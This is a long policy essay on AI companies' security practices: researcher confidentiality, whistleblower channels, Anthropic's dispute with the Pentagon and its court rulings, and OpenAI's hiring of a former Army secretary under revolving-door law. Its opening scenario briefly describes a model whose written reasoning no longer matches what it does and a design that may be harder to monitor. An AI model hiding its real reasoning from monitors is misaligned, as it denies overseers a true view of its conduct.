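Suppose a researcher finds that a new model's written reasoning no longer matches what the model does. This could be a serious danger or a measurement error. Three people at other organisations have studied the same problem, so she emails them a four-page summary that leaves out the model's name and the details of its design. One of them finds an error in her test, which saves her a month and the company a false alarm. Most scientists would call sharing results this way good practice. It is especially useful in safety research, where her own colleagues may have a launch date to meet and the people at risk are mostly outside the company.

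Under a need-to-know rule, she committed a violation by sending the summary, even if it contained no secrets. Compliance depends on whether someone with the authority to do so had approved those three people for that information, regardless of her judgement of what was sensitive or the experts' good character.

There are decent reasons for this, even if it sounds petty. She cannot know what a rival or a foreign intelligence service already has, and a detail that looks harmless to her may be the one they were missing. The company doesn't protect the experts' phones, and the experts may in good faith mention the result to a friend who knows a journalist.

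Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Researchers consider this a good defence, but someone trained in need-to-know would hardly accept it, because it means the author decided alone what was safe to release.

Disappearing messages cause a similar misunderstanding. Many people who care about security use them so that someone who later steals their phone won't find old messages on it. To an investigator looking for a leak, the same setting looks like an attempt to destroy evidence. It also leaves innocent people unable to prove what they said.

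Editing sometimes cannot solve the problem, as Astra shows. The design that reportedly improved the model's performance is valuable to competitors, but it may also make the model harder to monitor. An outside expert can't judge the danger without learning something about the secret design. In a case like this, OpenAI has to choose between sharing some details with a few outsiders and asking everyone to trust its own assessment.

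### Rules that could serve both

Intelligence agencies have faced the same choice, and they allow some outside scrutiny. Inspectors general have clearance to examine secret programmes, and congressional committees oversee the agencies. A 1998 US law lets agency staff report urgent concerns, including classified material, to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. These arrangements have often worked badly, but they exist because an organisation that decides alone who may examine its mistakes tends to hide them. A company that adopts the need-to-know rule without inspectors leaves out the oversight that agencies combine with it.

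The simplest improvement would be for an AI company to write down, before an audit begins, which employees may talk to the evaluator, about which models or incidents, and on which systems. Employees would need no further permission within those limits. Requests outside those limits would go to a reviewer who had to answer within a couple of days and did not report to the team under examination. Korbak would then have known whether he was breaking a rule, and OpenAI could have cited the rule if he was.

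The channel should also keep its messages. This protects the company against leaks and the employee against false accusations, but people speak less freely when their employer might read what they write. An evaluator sometimes most needs to hear the things an employee would not want a manager to see. One option is to let only a body independent of management, such as the Safety and Security Committee, open the records, and only after a specific complaint.

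Another approach is to have evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and work on the company's machines, so that they can study a secret design without it leaving the building. The agreements of November 2026 are a step in this direction. However, an evaluator who depends on a company for access may become reluctant to criticise it. A contract could reduce this risk by letting the evaluator publish its conclusions and allowing the company to remove trade secrets but not unwelcome findings.

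Whistleblower protection is for when these channels fail. In June 2024 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They argued that ordinary protections were too weak because they mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks of AI did not involve breaking the law. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also wanted companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed, but accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

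In August 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, a US senator wrote to Altman to ask about non-disclosure agreements that might illegally stop OpenAI employees from reporting safety concerns to regulators. Whistleblowers had already complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior with the power to act. It does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR or Redwood.

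Such laws might have helped Aschenbrenner, who reported a danger to his superiors and says he suffered for it. They fit the 2026 cases less well. The House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but Korbak and Balesni say they were doing their jobs, and Wang says she clicked on the wrong email. The Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Since OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for doing so, it could make the promise and still defend all three dismissals.

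## Anthropic's intelligence recruits and its dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic has also recruited former officials, and in August 2025 it announced a council of them to advise it on national security. Six months later it refused terms that the Pentagon demanded, and the government then declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute is the closest thing to a test of the claim that hiring former officials ties a company to the government. The test is imperfect because the recruits do very different jobs and few of them have any power over what Anthropic does.

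### The advisory council

Anthropic named 11 people to its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council (Anthropic, 2025). Three had held senior intelligence posts: David Cohen as deputy director of the CIA, Dave Luber as head of cybersecurity at the NSA, and Christopher Fonzone as chief lawyer of the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies. The council also included Patrick Shanahan, who was acting secretary of defense in the first Trump administration after more than thirty years at Boeing, and Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, who had each led the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons.

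Four others came from Congress. Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, had sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, had chaired the subcommittee that oversees about $800 billion of defence and intelligence spending. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken had advised the leaders of the House and the Senate on national security. The last member, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

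Constantin mentions the council in an article about how AI companies defend themselves against spies. Anthropic said the members would help find uses for AI in fields such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, deepen the company's partnerships with government, and support standards for responsible use, but it did not mention protecting its own secrets. Luber could advise on that after 38 years in government, but a former chair of defence appropriations is more useful for understanding how the Pentagon spends money.

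Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the council as a way to secure a place in a lucrative market. The timing supports this reading. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million a month earlier, and in August, the same month the council was formed, the company offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1.

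The council's published terms give it no decision-making power, such as a vote or a veto, and include no promise that Anthropic will consult it before signing a contract. According to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The seven founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters that shareholders vote on, including the choice of the remaining directors.

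Fontaine was both a trustee and a council member when Anthropic announced the council. The company lists national security among the kinds of expertise it wants on the trust. The trust can replace most of the board, so it is a better place to look for security experts with real influence at Anthropic than the council, whose members are better known.

### Staff who watch for insiders

Anthropic's "internal risk" staff are more like the former FBI agents at OpenAI. Constantin writes, citing the Financial Times, that the company recruited them from US intelligence agencies to watch its employees. Their names, number and former agencies are not public. Anthropic told the newspaper in general terms that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk.

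Anthropic's warnings to investors about fake applicants and pressure on staff give a better idea of why it wanted former intelligence officials. It expected to "continue to be targeted" by fake applicants.

These threats require different skills. A company can catch a false applicant before they start by checking documents, speaking to former employers and insisting on meeting the person. Those checks won't catch an employee who passed them honestly and later came under pressure, so investigators have to notice a change in behaviour or, better, hear about the approach from the employee. A former recruiter of agents could warn staff what to expect. But employees who think the internal-risk team exists to catch them may be afraid to report a blackmail attempt, so a team with an intelligence background has to work at being approachable.

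It is hard to tell how well the team performs. In Anthropic's best-known lapse of 2026, contractors at outside firms accessed its unreleased Mythos model for several weeks. A team that watches employees could easily have missed them.

### A strategist from the Pentagon

James Baker joined Anthropic in May 2026. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he is the company's "strategist-in-residence" and leads analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China. From 2015 to 2025 he ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that studies how slow changes in technology, economics and society will affect war decades later. In 2016 it concluded that robots and AI would make fighting cheaper and reduce the advantage of expensive weapons such as $90 million jets.

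Baker told Defense One that people were not thinking enough about AI that improves itself, and that he worried most about whether present institutions could survive it. He called this a problem that would last for decades. He is also a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to its profile *Jim Baker*. Neither job seems to involve protecting model weights or selling software to the army.

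He is also an odd example of a recruit who brings a company closer to the government. The Trump administration closed his office in March 2025 but reopened a smaller version that October. When he arrived at Anthropic, federal agencies were removing the company's products on the president's orders.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of how that happened, most of it undisputed. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, through other companies' platforms in March 2025.

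Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations (breaking into other people's networks). They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", broadly the use of weapons that kill without a person making the decision.

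Both limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon did not seem to mind the limits at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared the company to support Top Secret projects.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that surveillance law predated AI, and that Claude might gather more information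 about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument that the law should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. A commander who depends on software needs to know that its maker will not object halfway through an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials telephone the company in real time to ask for exceptions to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, the offer was a poor one, because waiting on the phone could delay officials in an emergency.

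The Pentagon became more suspicious after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of its tools.

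### From an ultimatum to a security finding

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon as secretary of war, met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts the use of its products in defence work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply something essential.

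Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon around the same time.

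Officials did not act entirely as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". It is easier to believe that a negotiator would use a designation to get a better deal than that he would be close to signing a contract with a company he thought might disable the army's software in wartime.

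### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed in about 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
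| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in Michael's four-page memo. He had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could do neither. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot see into it, change it or switch it off. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use.

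By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Its remaining objection was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond. She also ruled that section 3252 gave Hegseth no authority to make all defence contractors boycott the company. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* reported that she had called the government's conduct "Orwellian" in an earlier ruling that temporarily blocked the designation.

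Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, the majority in Washington, applied a broader law, which they read to cover a supplier who designs a product so that it will not do certain things. They accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the point about Anthropic having no access, they reasoned that it trains each new version of Claude and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever.

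Both courts have a point about access. Anthropic can't access a model during an operation, which was the frightening possibility in Michael's memo. But a department that wants to keep up with the technology depends on what Anthropic trains into the next model. The Pentagon's own tests reduce this risk, because they would probably expose a model that refused military tasks before anyone relied on it. They would be less likely to find a refusal that appeared only in rare circumstances.

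The majority's reasoning is weaker at explaining why only Anthropic was treated this way. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "black box". Both descriptions fit every leading company's models. Anthropic differed from the other companies by refusing to sign, and the majority said so when it rejected the free-speech claim.

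Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. In her view, that did not describe a contractor openly enforcing the terms of its contract. She also described the choice facing whichever company replaced Anthropic after the ruling: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". This may matter for longer than anything that happens to Anthropic, since other suppliers now know that a refusal can lead to such a designation.

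The two rulings are compatible, at least on what the laws mean. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling rejects the wider ban. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

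The court had not announced a decision on that request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. Appeals from both rulings could last for years.

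### What the refusal cost

Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the judges declined to suspend the designation during the case. They described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company and gave more weight to the Pentagon's needs during a war.

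In October, Anthropic was still warning investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It warned that customers might delay buying Claude or ask for extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of "political backlash" over its views on AI safety. Companies list a wide range of possible risks in IPO filings, partly to avoid shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings do not show how much business Anthropic lost. The company still listed its shares in November.

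### Engineers at the NSA

Anthropic kept working with parts of the government throughout the dispute. In April 2026 it briefed senior officials on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave government partners access to it. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, and the company called the talks productive. Lin cited this cooperation as a reason to doubt that the government believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

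The closest cooperation was with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use Mythos. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) says that the purpose was offensive operations, and that two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and adapted the model.

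Small Wars Journal (2026) called the arrangement legally murky. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it could still use them in June. But bringing in engineers to get more out of a new model seems inconsistent with phasing the products out. It is unclear whether the engineers stayed after the deadline in early September.

The work did not obviously break Anthropic's own rules either. Its terms for the Pentagon had allowed offensive cyber operations before the dispute, and hacking a foreign network is neither mass surveillance of Americans nor autonomous killing. The work could still conflict with the surveillance limit, because the NSA collects some Americans' messages when it intercepts foreigners' messages. That would depend largely on what the NSA did with Mythos after breaking into a network, and on whether its terms for the model, which are not public,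 contained the same limits.

This is a much more substantial tie to the government than the advisory council. The council's members advise Anthropic from outside, and only three of them had held senior intelligence posts. The engineers are Anthropic employees who work inside the NSA, helping it with a task it cares about. They presumably learn things about the agency's needs that Anthropic could use in designing later models.

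### What the refusal rules out

Having former officials as advisers does not guarantee that a company will do what the government wants. Anthropic had a former acting defence secretary and three former intelligence leaders to consult, a Top Secret clearance and a large contract, and only two restrictions were in dispute. It still refused to sign, and went to court when the government punished it.

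The dispute is weaker evidence about companies where security veterans have real authority. Even if all 11 members of the council had urged Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms, they could not have made him do so. It is not public whether he asked for their advice or what they advised. A former general on the board, or a former official in charge of government contracts, might have more effect.

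Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions by the time it refused to drop the last two. Advisers tasked with deepening its partnerships may have encouraged those earlier concessions. But the hope of more government business would have been reason enough to make them, and the Pentagon was using Claude Gov five months before the council existed.

It is also hard to say which part of the government a company is supposed to be tied to. Hegseth wanted Claude out of the Pentagon while the NSA, which is part of his department, was finding new uses for it. The court docket also lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials. People with careers in security evidently do not all side with the Pentagon's current leadership. They may be loyal to their former agency, or to a view of how the armed forces should behave,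 and so could encourage a company to cooperate with the NSA while resisting Hegseth.

The council did not give Anthropic much political protection either. Shanahan, Gordon-Hagerty and Hodges had all served in the first Trump administration, but the second one still blacklisted the company.

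## Dan Driscoll and the rules on officials who join AI companies

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had left office as Secretary of the Army in September. As the Army's civilian head, Driscoll oversaw nearly one million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilian staff. Unlike the members of Anthropic's council, he will work directly with OpenAI's leaders and teams, and with officials in allied countries. He left government so recently that most of the American rules on former officials still apply to him, so his case helps show what those rules prevent.

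### What OpenAI hired him to do

Driscoll's title is senior counselor for national security modernization, a new position. OpenAI says he will advise on how advanced AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, focusing on helping American allies use it responsibly. He will also promote projects that "support the buildout of democratic AI", which roughly means AI that democracies build and control, and help OpenAI's teams understand what national security institutions need.

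Most of these duties involve getting more governments to use AI, and the last amounts to market research. The defence work is connected to Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for helping allies and partners withstand cyber attacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role* that OpenAI said the appointment builds on Daybreak, which it has opened to Ukraine and pitched to American utilities. But Daybreak protects other people's networks, and none of the duties OpenAI described involves guarding its own model weights or watching for spies among its staff.

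Driscoll's record suits this kind of job. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, writes that Driscoll pushed for cheap battlefield drones, less red tape for the companies that make them, and commercial software instead of programs custom-built for the military. He also made several trips across Europe to broker talks on ending the war in Ukraine, so he presumably knows many of the allied officials OpenAI would like to meet.

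Gwanhoo Lee, who chairs the information technology department at American University's business school, told Rogelberg that OpenAI was hiring important officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government agencies. He also thought the appointment could raise concerns about conflicts of interest. One such concern is that an official who hopes for a job in an industry may favour it while in office. Driscoll supported the use of commercial software, which OpenAI sells. There is no evidence that he did so for OpenAI's benefit, and plenty of people with no stake in the company think the military should buy more software off the shelf.

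The other concern is what Driscoll does next. He knows what the Army plans to buy and who will decide, and some of those people used to work for him. This concern remains even though OpenAI's stated purpose is to help the United States and its allies use AI responsibly, because the company also profits when they use more of it.

Driscoll's connections may be less useful at the Pentagon than his old title suggests. He resigned after 18 months, following widely reported disagreements with Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, over promotions and the scale of modernisation. But he went to law school with Vice President JD Vance.

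### The defence business he joined

OpenAI had been selling to the military for some time before it hired Driscoll. In 2024 it recruited Katrina Mulligan to run its national security policy and partnerships. She had been chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, who was Army secretary under President Biden before Driscoll held the post. Later that year OpenAI formed a partnership with Anduril, an American weapons maker, to combine its models with Anduril's data on drone threats.

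In June 2025 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for combat and administrative work. The award did not come from the Army, which makes it less likely that Driscoll had any part in it.

The February 2026 agreement was more controversial. OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network just as Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had kept limits much like the ones Anthropic wanted, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and required human responsibility for the use of force. But the agreement allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. Critics replied that limits tied to existing law add little, since the law already lets agencies buy data about Americans that they might need a warrant to collect themselves. Within days OpenAI changed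 the wording to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data.

Mulligan publicly defended the agreement. She argued that how OpenAI supplied its models mattered more than the contract's wording, because the Pentagon would use them through the cloud and could not build them directly into weapons. Limiting the Pentagon to cloud access does protect against some uses, such as in a drone that has to choose a target without a network connection. It does much less to prevent surveillance, since an analyst can search people's records over a cloud service.

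Some of OpenAI's staff were not persuaded. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over the agreement in March. OpenAI responded that it recognised "people have strong views about these issues" and would keep discussing them with employees and others. It published principles in July, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026) says these are separate from the restrictions in the February agreement. OpenAI can revise the principles whenever it likes, and the Pentagon has not promised to follow them.

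OpenAI signed both agreements while Driscoll was still running the Army, so it did not need to hire him to start working with the Pentagon. He is more likely to help it expand that work or win similar business from allied governments.

### Similar hires at Microsoft and Meta

Other large developers have hired people with comparable careers. In 2025 Microsoft made Lisa Monaco its president of global affairs. She had been deputy attorney general under President Biden and, years earlier, head of the Justice Department's national security division. That September President Trump demanded that Microsoft fire her, calling her a threat to national security and citing the company's large government contracts.

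Dina Powell McCormick, a Republican who was a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, joined Meta's board in April 2025 and became the company's president and vice chairman in January 2026. Part of her job is to work with governments on building and paying for data centres.

A former official's contacts are more useful under some governments than others, and Monaco's case suggests that the wrong contacts can be a liability. Driscoll's usefulness in Washington may depend on whether Hegseth or Vance has more say over whether OpenAI gets what it wants.

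### The ban on contacting a former department

No law prevented Driscoll from joining OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*, most laws on people who move from government to business restrict only "representational" work, such as lobbying current officials. The exceptions are narrow rules for people who handled government purchases.

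The main law is section 207 of the federal criminal code, which appears in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The section makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, for former officials to contact the government on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence it. A wilful violation can lead to five years in prison.

One of its bans prohibits former officials, for life, from lobbying any federal agency or court about a particular matter that they worked on "personally and substantially", if it involved specific parties at the time. For example, if Driscoll had approved an Army contract with a software company, he could never argue that company's case over the contract, even to a department he had never worked in. The ban does not cover general policies, such as a decision that the Army should buy more commercial software, because they involve no specific party. Such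 a decision could still be worth more to OpenAI than any single contract.

A two-year ban covers matters that were pending under the official's responsibility during their last year, if they knew or should have known about them. It applies even to matters the official never worked on. For most officials the ban covers few matters, but for a Secretary of the Army it covers many, because the Secretary is responsible for practically everything the Army does.

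A further ban prevents senior officials, for one year after they leave, from contacting anyone in their old department to seek official action on any matter, including one that began after they left. The Office of Government Ethics counts former officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees, as senior employees. The Secretary of the Army is on level II of that scale. Officials on level I, such as the defense secretary, must wait two years and also may not lobby top appointees in other departments. Hegseth would therefore face a stricter ban than Driscoll if he took the same job.

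Driscoll's one-year ban covers contact with the Navy, the Air Force and the NSA as well as the Army. The ethics office can divide a large department into separate parts, so that someone who leaves one part may contact the others straight away, but this doesn't apply to officials on the Executive Schedule, such as Driscoll. He also served as acting director of the ATF, the Justice Department agency that enforces federal gun laws. If he still held that job during his last year in government, the ban probably covers the Justice Department too.

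The law has exceptions that allow a former official, for example, to testify under oath or to give an agency purely scientific or technical information through a procedure the agency accepts. OpenAI would have little reason to rely on the exception for technical information, because many of its engineers know more about its models than Driscoll does.

### Governments abroad

Section 207 is much less strict about work with allied governments, the part of the job that OpenAI emphasised. Its bans on contact concern American officials, so from his first day Driscoll can try to persuade a British or Polish defence minister to buy OpenAI's products. OpenAI may have chosen the focus on allies partly for this reason, although his experience in Europe is enough to explain it.

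One rule bars former senior officials, for a year after leaving office, from representing a foreign government before American officials or advising it on how to influence them. Driscoll could therefore help Ukraine's government use Daybreak to protect its power stations, but if Ukraine wanted the United States to pay for the service, he could not help it make the request until September 2027. The ban on private advice is unusual in section 207.

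### The extra rule for senior defence officials

Congress added a further restriction in 2017, at the urging of Senator John McCain. Section 1045 of that year's defence act limits lobbying by former generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank. Under the Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), officers with one or two stars and equivalent civilians must wait a year, while officers with three or four stars and "very senior" civilians must wait two.

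A Secretary outranks every general in the Army, so Driscoll probably has to wait until September 2028. The department might instead use the pay test from section 207, under which he counts only as a "senior" official, and end his wait a year earlier. Paul Nakasone, who retired as a four-star general, had completed his two-year wait by mid-2026.

Section 1045 bars former officials from lobbying generals or political appointees inside the Pentagon, but lets them help colleagues prepare to do so. They may not lobby top officials elsewhere in the government, for example at the White House, about a matter in which the Pentagon is a party, such as a contract, or do research or planning for someone else who does. Driscoll could therefore write a colleague's talking points for a meeting with Hegseth about a Pentagon contract, but not for a meeting with Vance about the same contract.

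The rule also does not cover lobbying of colonels or career civil servants, who often have a large say in what the Pentagon buys. It allows companies to answer public requests for bids and to hold technical discussions that an existing contract requires, although Section 207 may still bar a former official from taking part in either.

The biggest weakness of section 1045 is that Congress attached no penalty to it. The Department of Defense lets "an appropriate official" decide whether a violation should affect the person or a purchase. This matters for the contact by Driscoll that would worry people most, a call to Vance about a Pentagon contract unrelated to the Army. Section 207 would probably not apply, because the vice president does not work for Driscoll's old department, so only section 1045 would forbid the call.

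### Rules for people who handled purchases

The procurement rules come closest to banning officials from taking a job. Under the Procurement Integrity Act, some officials, such as programme managers and those who choose the winning bid, may not accept pay from a contractor for a year after playing a major part in awarding or running a contract with it worth more than $10 million. The act also forbids officials to reveal competitors' bids, or the government's assessment of them, before the government awards the contract.

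These rules are stricter than section 207 because a person who breaks the pay rule cannot fix the violation by staying out of meetings. But they seldom affect someone as senior as a Secretary, who usually sets budgets and policies and lets others choose suppliers. They would affect Driscoll only if he had personally decided on a large award to OpenAI, and nobody has suggested that he did.

A 2008 law also requires some senior defence officials who worked on large purchases to ask the department's ethics lawyers for a written opinion before taking pay from a defence contractor within two years of leaving office. The opinion tells them what they may do in the new job, but it cannot stop them from doing work that the law allows.

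Officials who discuss a job with a company while still in government must also stay out of decisions that would affect its finances. If Driscoll and OpenAI began discussing a job while he was still Secretary, he would have had to stay out of any decision about the company.

### What Driscoll may do, and when

The table shows how these rules apply to things OpenAI might want from him, assuming that section 1045 covers him for two years and that Congress does not change it. The exact day in September depends on when he formally left office.

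| Activity | Until September 2027 | September 2027 to September 2028 | After September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a general or political appointee at the Pentagon to buy OpenAI's models | Crime | Breaks section 1045 | Legal |
| Ask a colonel or career civil servant at the Pentagon to buy them | Crime | Legal | Legal |
| Lobby the White House about a Pentagon contract | Breaks section 1045 | Breaks section 1045 | Legal |
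| Help colleagues prepare to lobby the Pentagon | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Help colleagues prepare to lobby the White House about a Pentagon contract | Breaks section 1045 | Breaks section 1045 | Legal |
| Persuade an allied government to use OpenAI's models | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Advise an allied government on how to lobby Washington | Crime | Legal | Legal |

Two of the bans in section 207 override the "legal" entries for direct lobbying. Until September 2028, Driscoll may not lobby anyone in the federal government about an Army contract that was pending in his last year, and he may never lobby them about one he worked on himself.

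The fourth row is probably the most important for OpenAI. On his first day, Driscoll could tell the sales team which office controls a budget, which general distrusts cloud software and what went wrong with the last supplier. He could read a draft proposal and explain why the Army would reject it. A colleague would then meet the officials, who might never learn that Driscoll had helped. He could not pass on classified information or a competitor's confidential bid, but much of what an experienced official knows falls outside those restrictions.

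Congress deliberately aimed most of these laws at contact, because officials may find it hard to refuse a request from a former boss. Advice given inside a company doesn't create that pressure. But it does give the company an advantage over competitors that have no former Secretary to ask, and section 207 does very little to limit that advantage.

### The Pentagon's proposal to loosen the rules

In 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to weaken section 1045. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD wants to water down curbs to let ex-officials lobby more* explains that the change would narrow the two-year ban to the particular agency or office where a person used to work, and would remove the limit on background work. The Pentagon argued that the present rule could cut it off from its former staff's expertise and make recruiting harder, and that the limit on background work was difficult to enforce.

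Some research supports the proposal. IDA, a nonprofit institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, reviewed several of the laws on former officials and found section 1045 "the most problematic". It thought the limit on background work had little to do with preventing improper influence and was a poor way to stop former officials from misusing inside information.

Critics think background work is the problem. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, called the Pentagon's reasoning a "cop-out". He said former officials commonly get around waiting periods by "consulting" for clients and letting others do the lobbying. Scott Amey, general counsel of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said loosening the rule would help companies win contracts through connections instead of the quality of their work. Public Citizen,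 a consumer group, wanted Congress to tighten the rule by restricting strategic consulting and business development as well.

IDA is right that the present rule is badly designed, since it forbids help with lobbying the White House but allows it with lobbying the Pentagon. But this could equally be a reason to make the rule consistent. Public Citizen's version would cover much of what OpenAI has hired Driscoll to do. It would also make senior government jobs less attractive to people who expect to work in the defence industry afterwards. Losing some of those people would hurt the government, and Pentagon recruiters would worry about this more than a watchdog group does.

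It is unclear whether Congress, which rejected a similar proposal in 2020, will agree to the change. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the House passed its version of the annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026, while the Senate failed to bring its version to the floor. By 18 September the two chambers were about to start negotiating a final text. Responsible Statecraft had earlier reported that it was uncertain whether the Senate's version would include the proposal.

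The change would make only a limited difference to Driscoll, even if it applied to people who had already left. Section 207 would still bar him from lobbying any part of the Pentagon until September 2027. During the following year he could lobby generals and appointees everywhere except in the Army. Ending the limit on background work would benefit him more, because he could immediately help OpenAI plan its lobbying of the White House.

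### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

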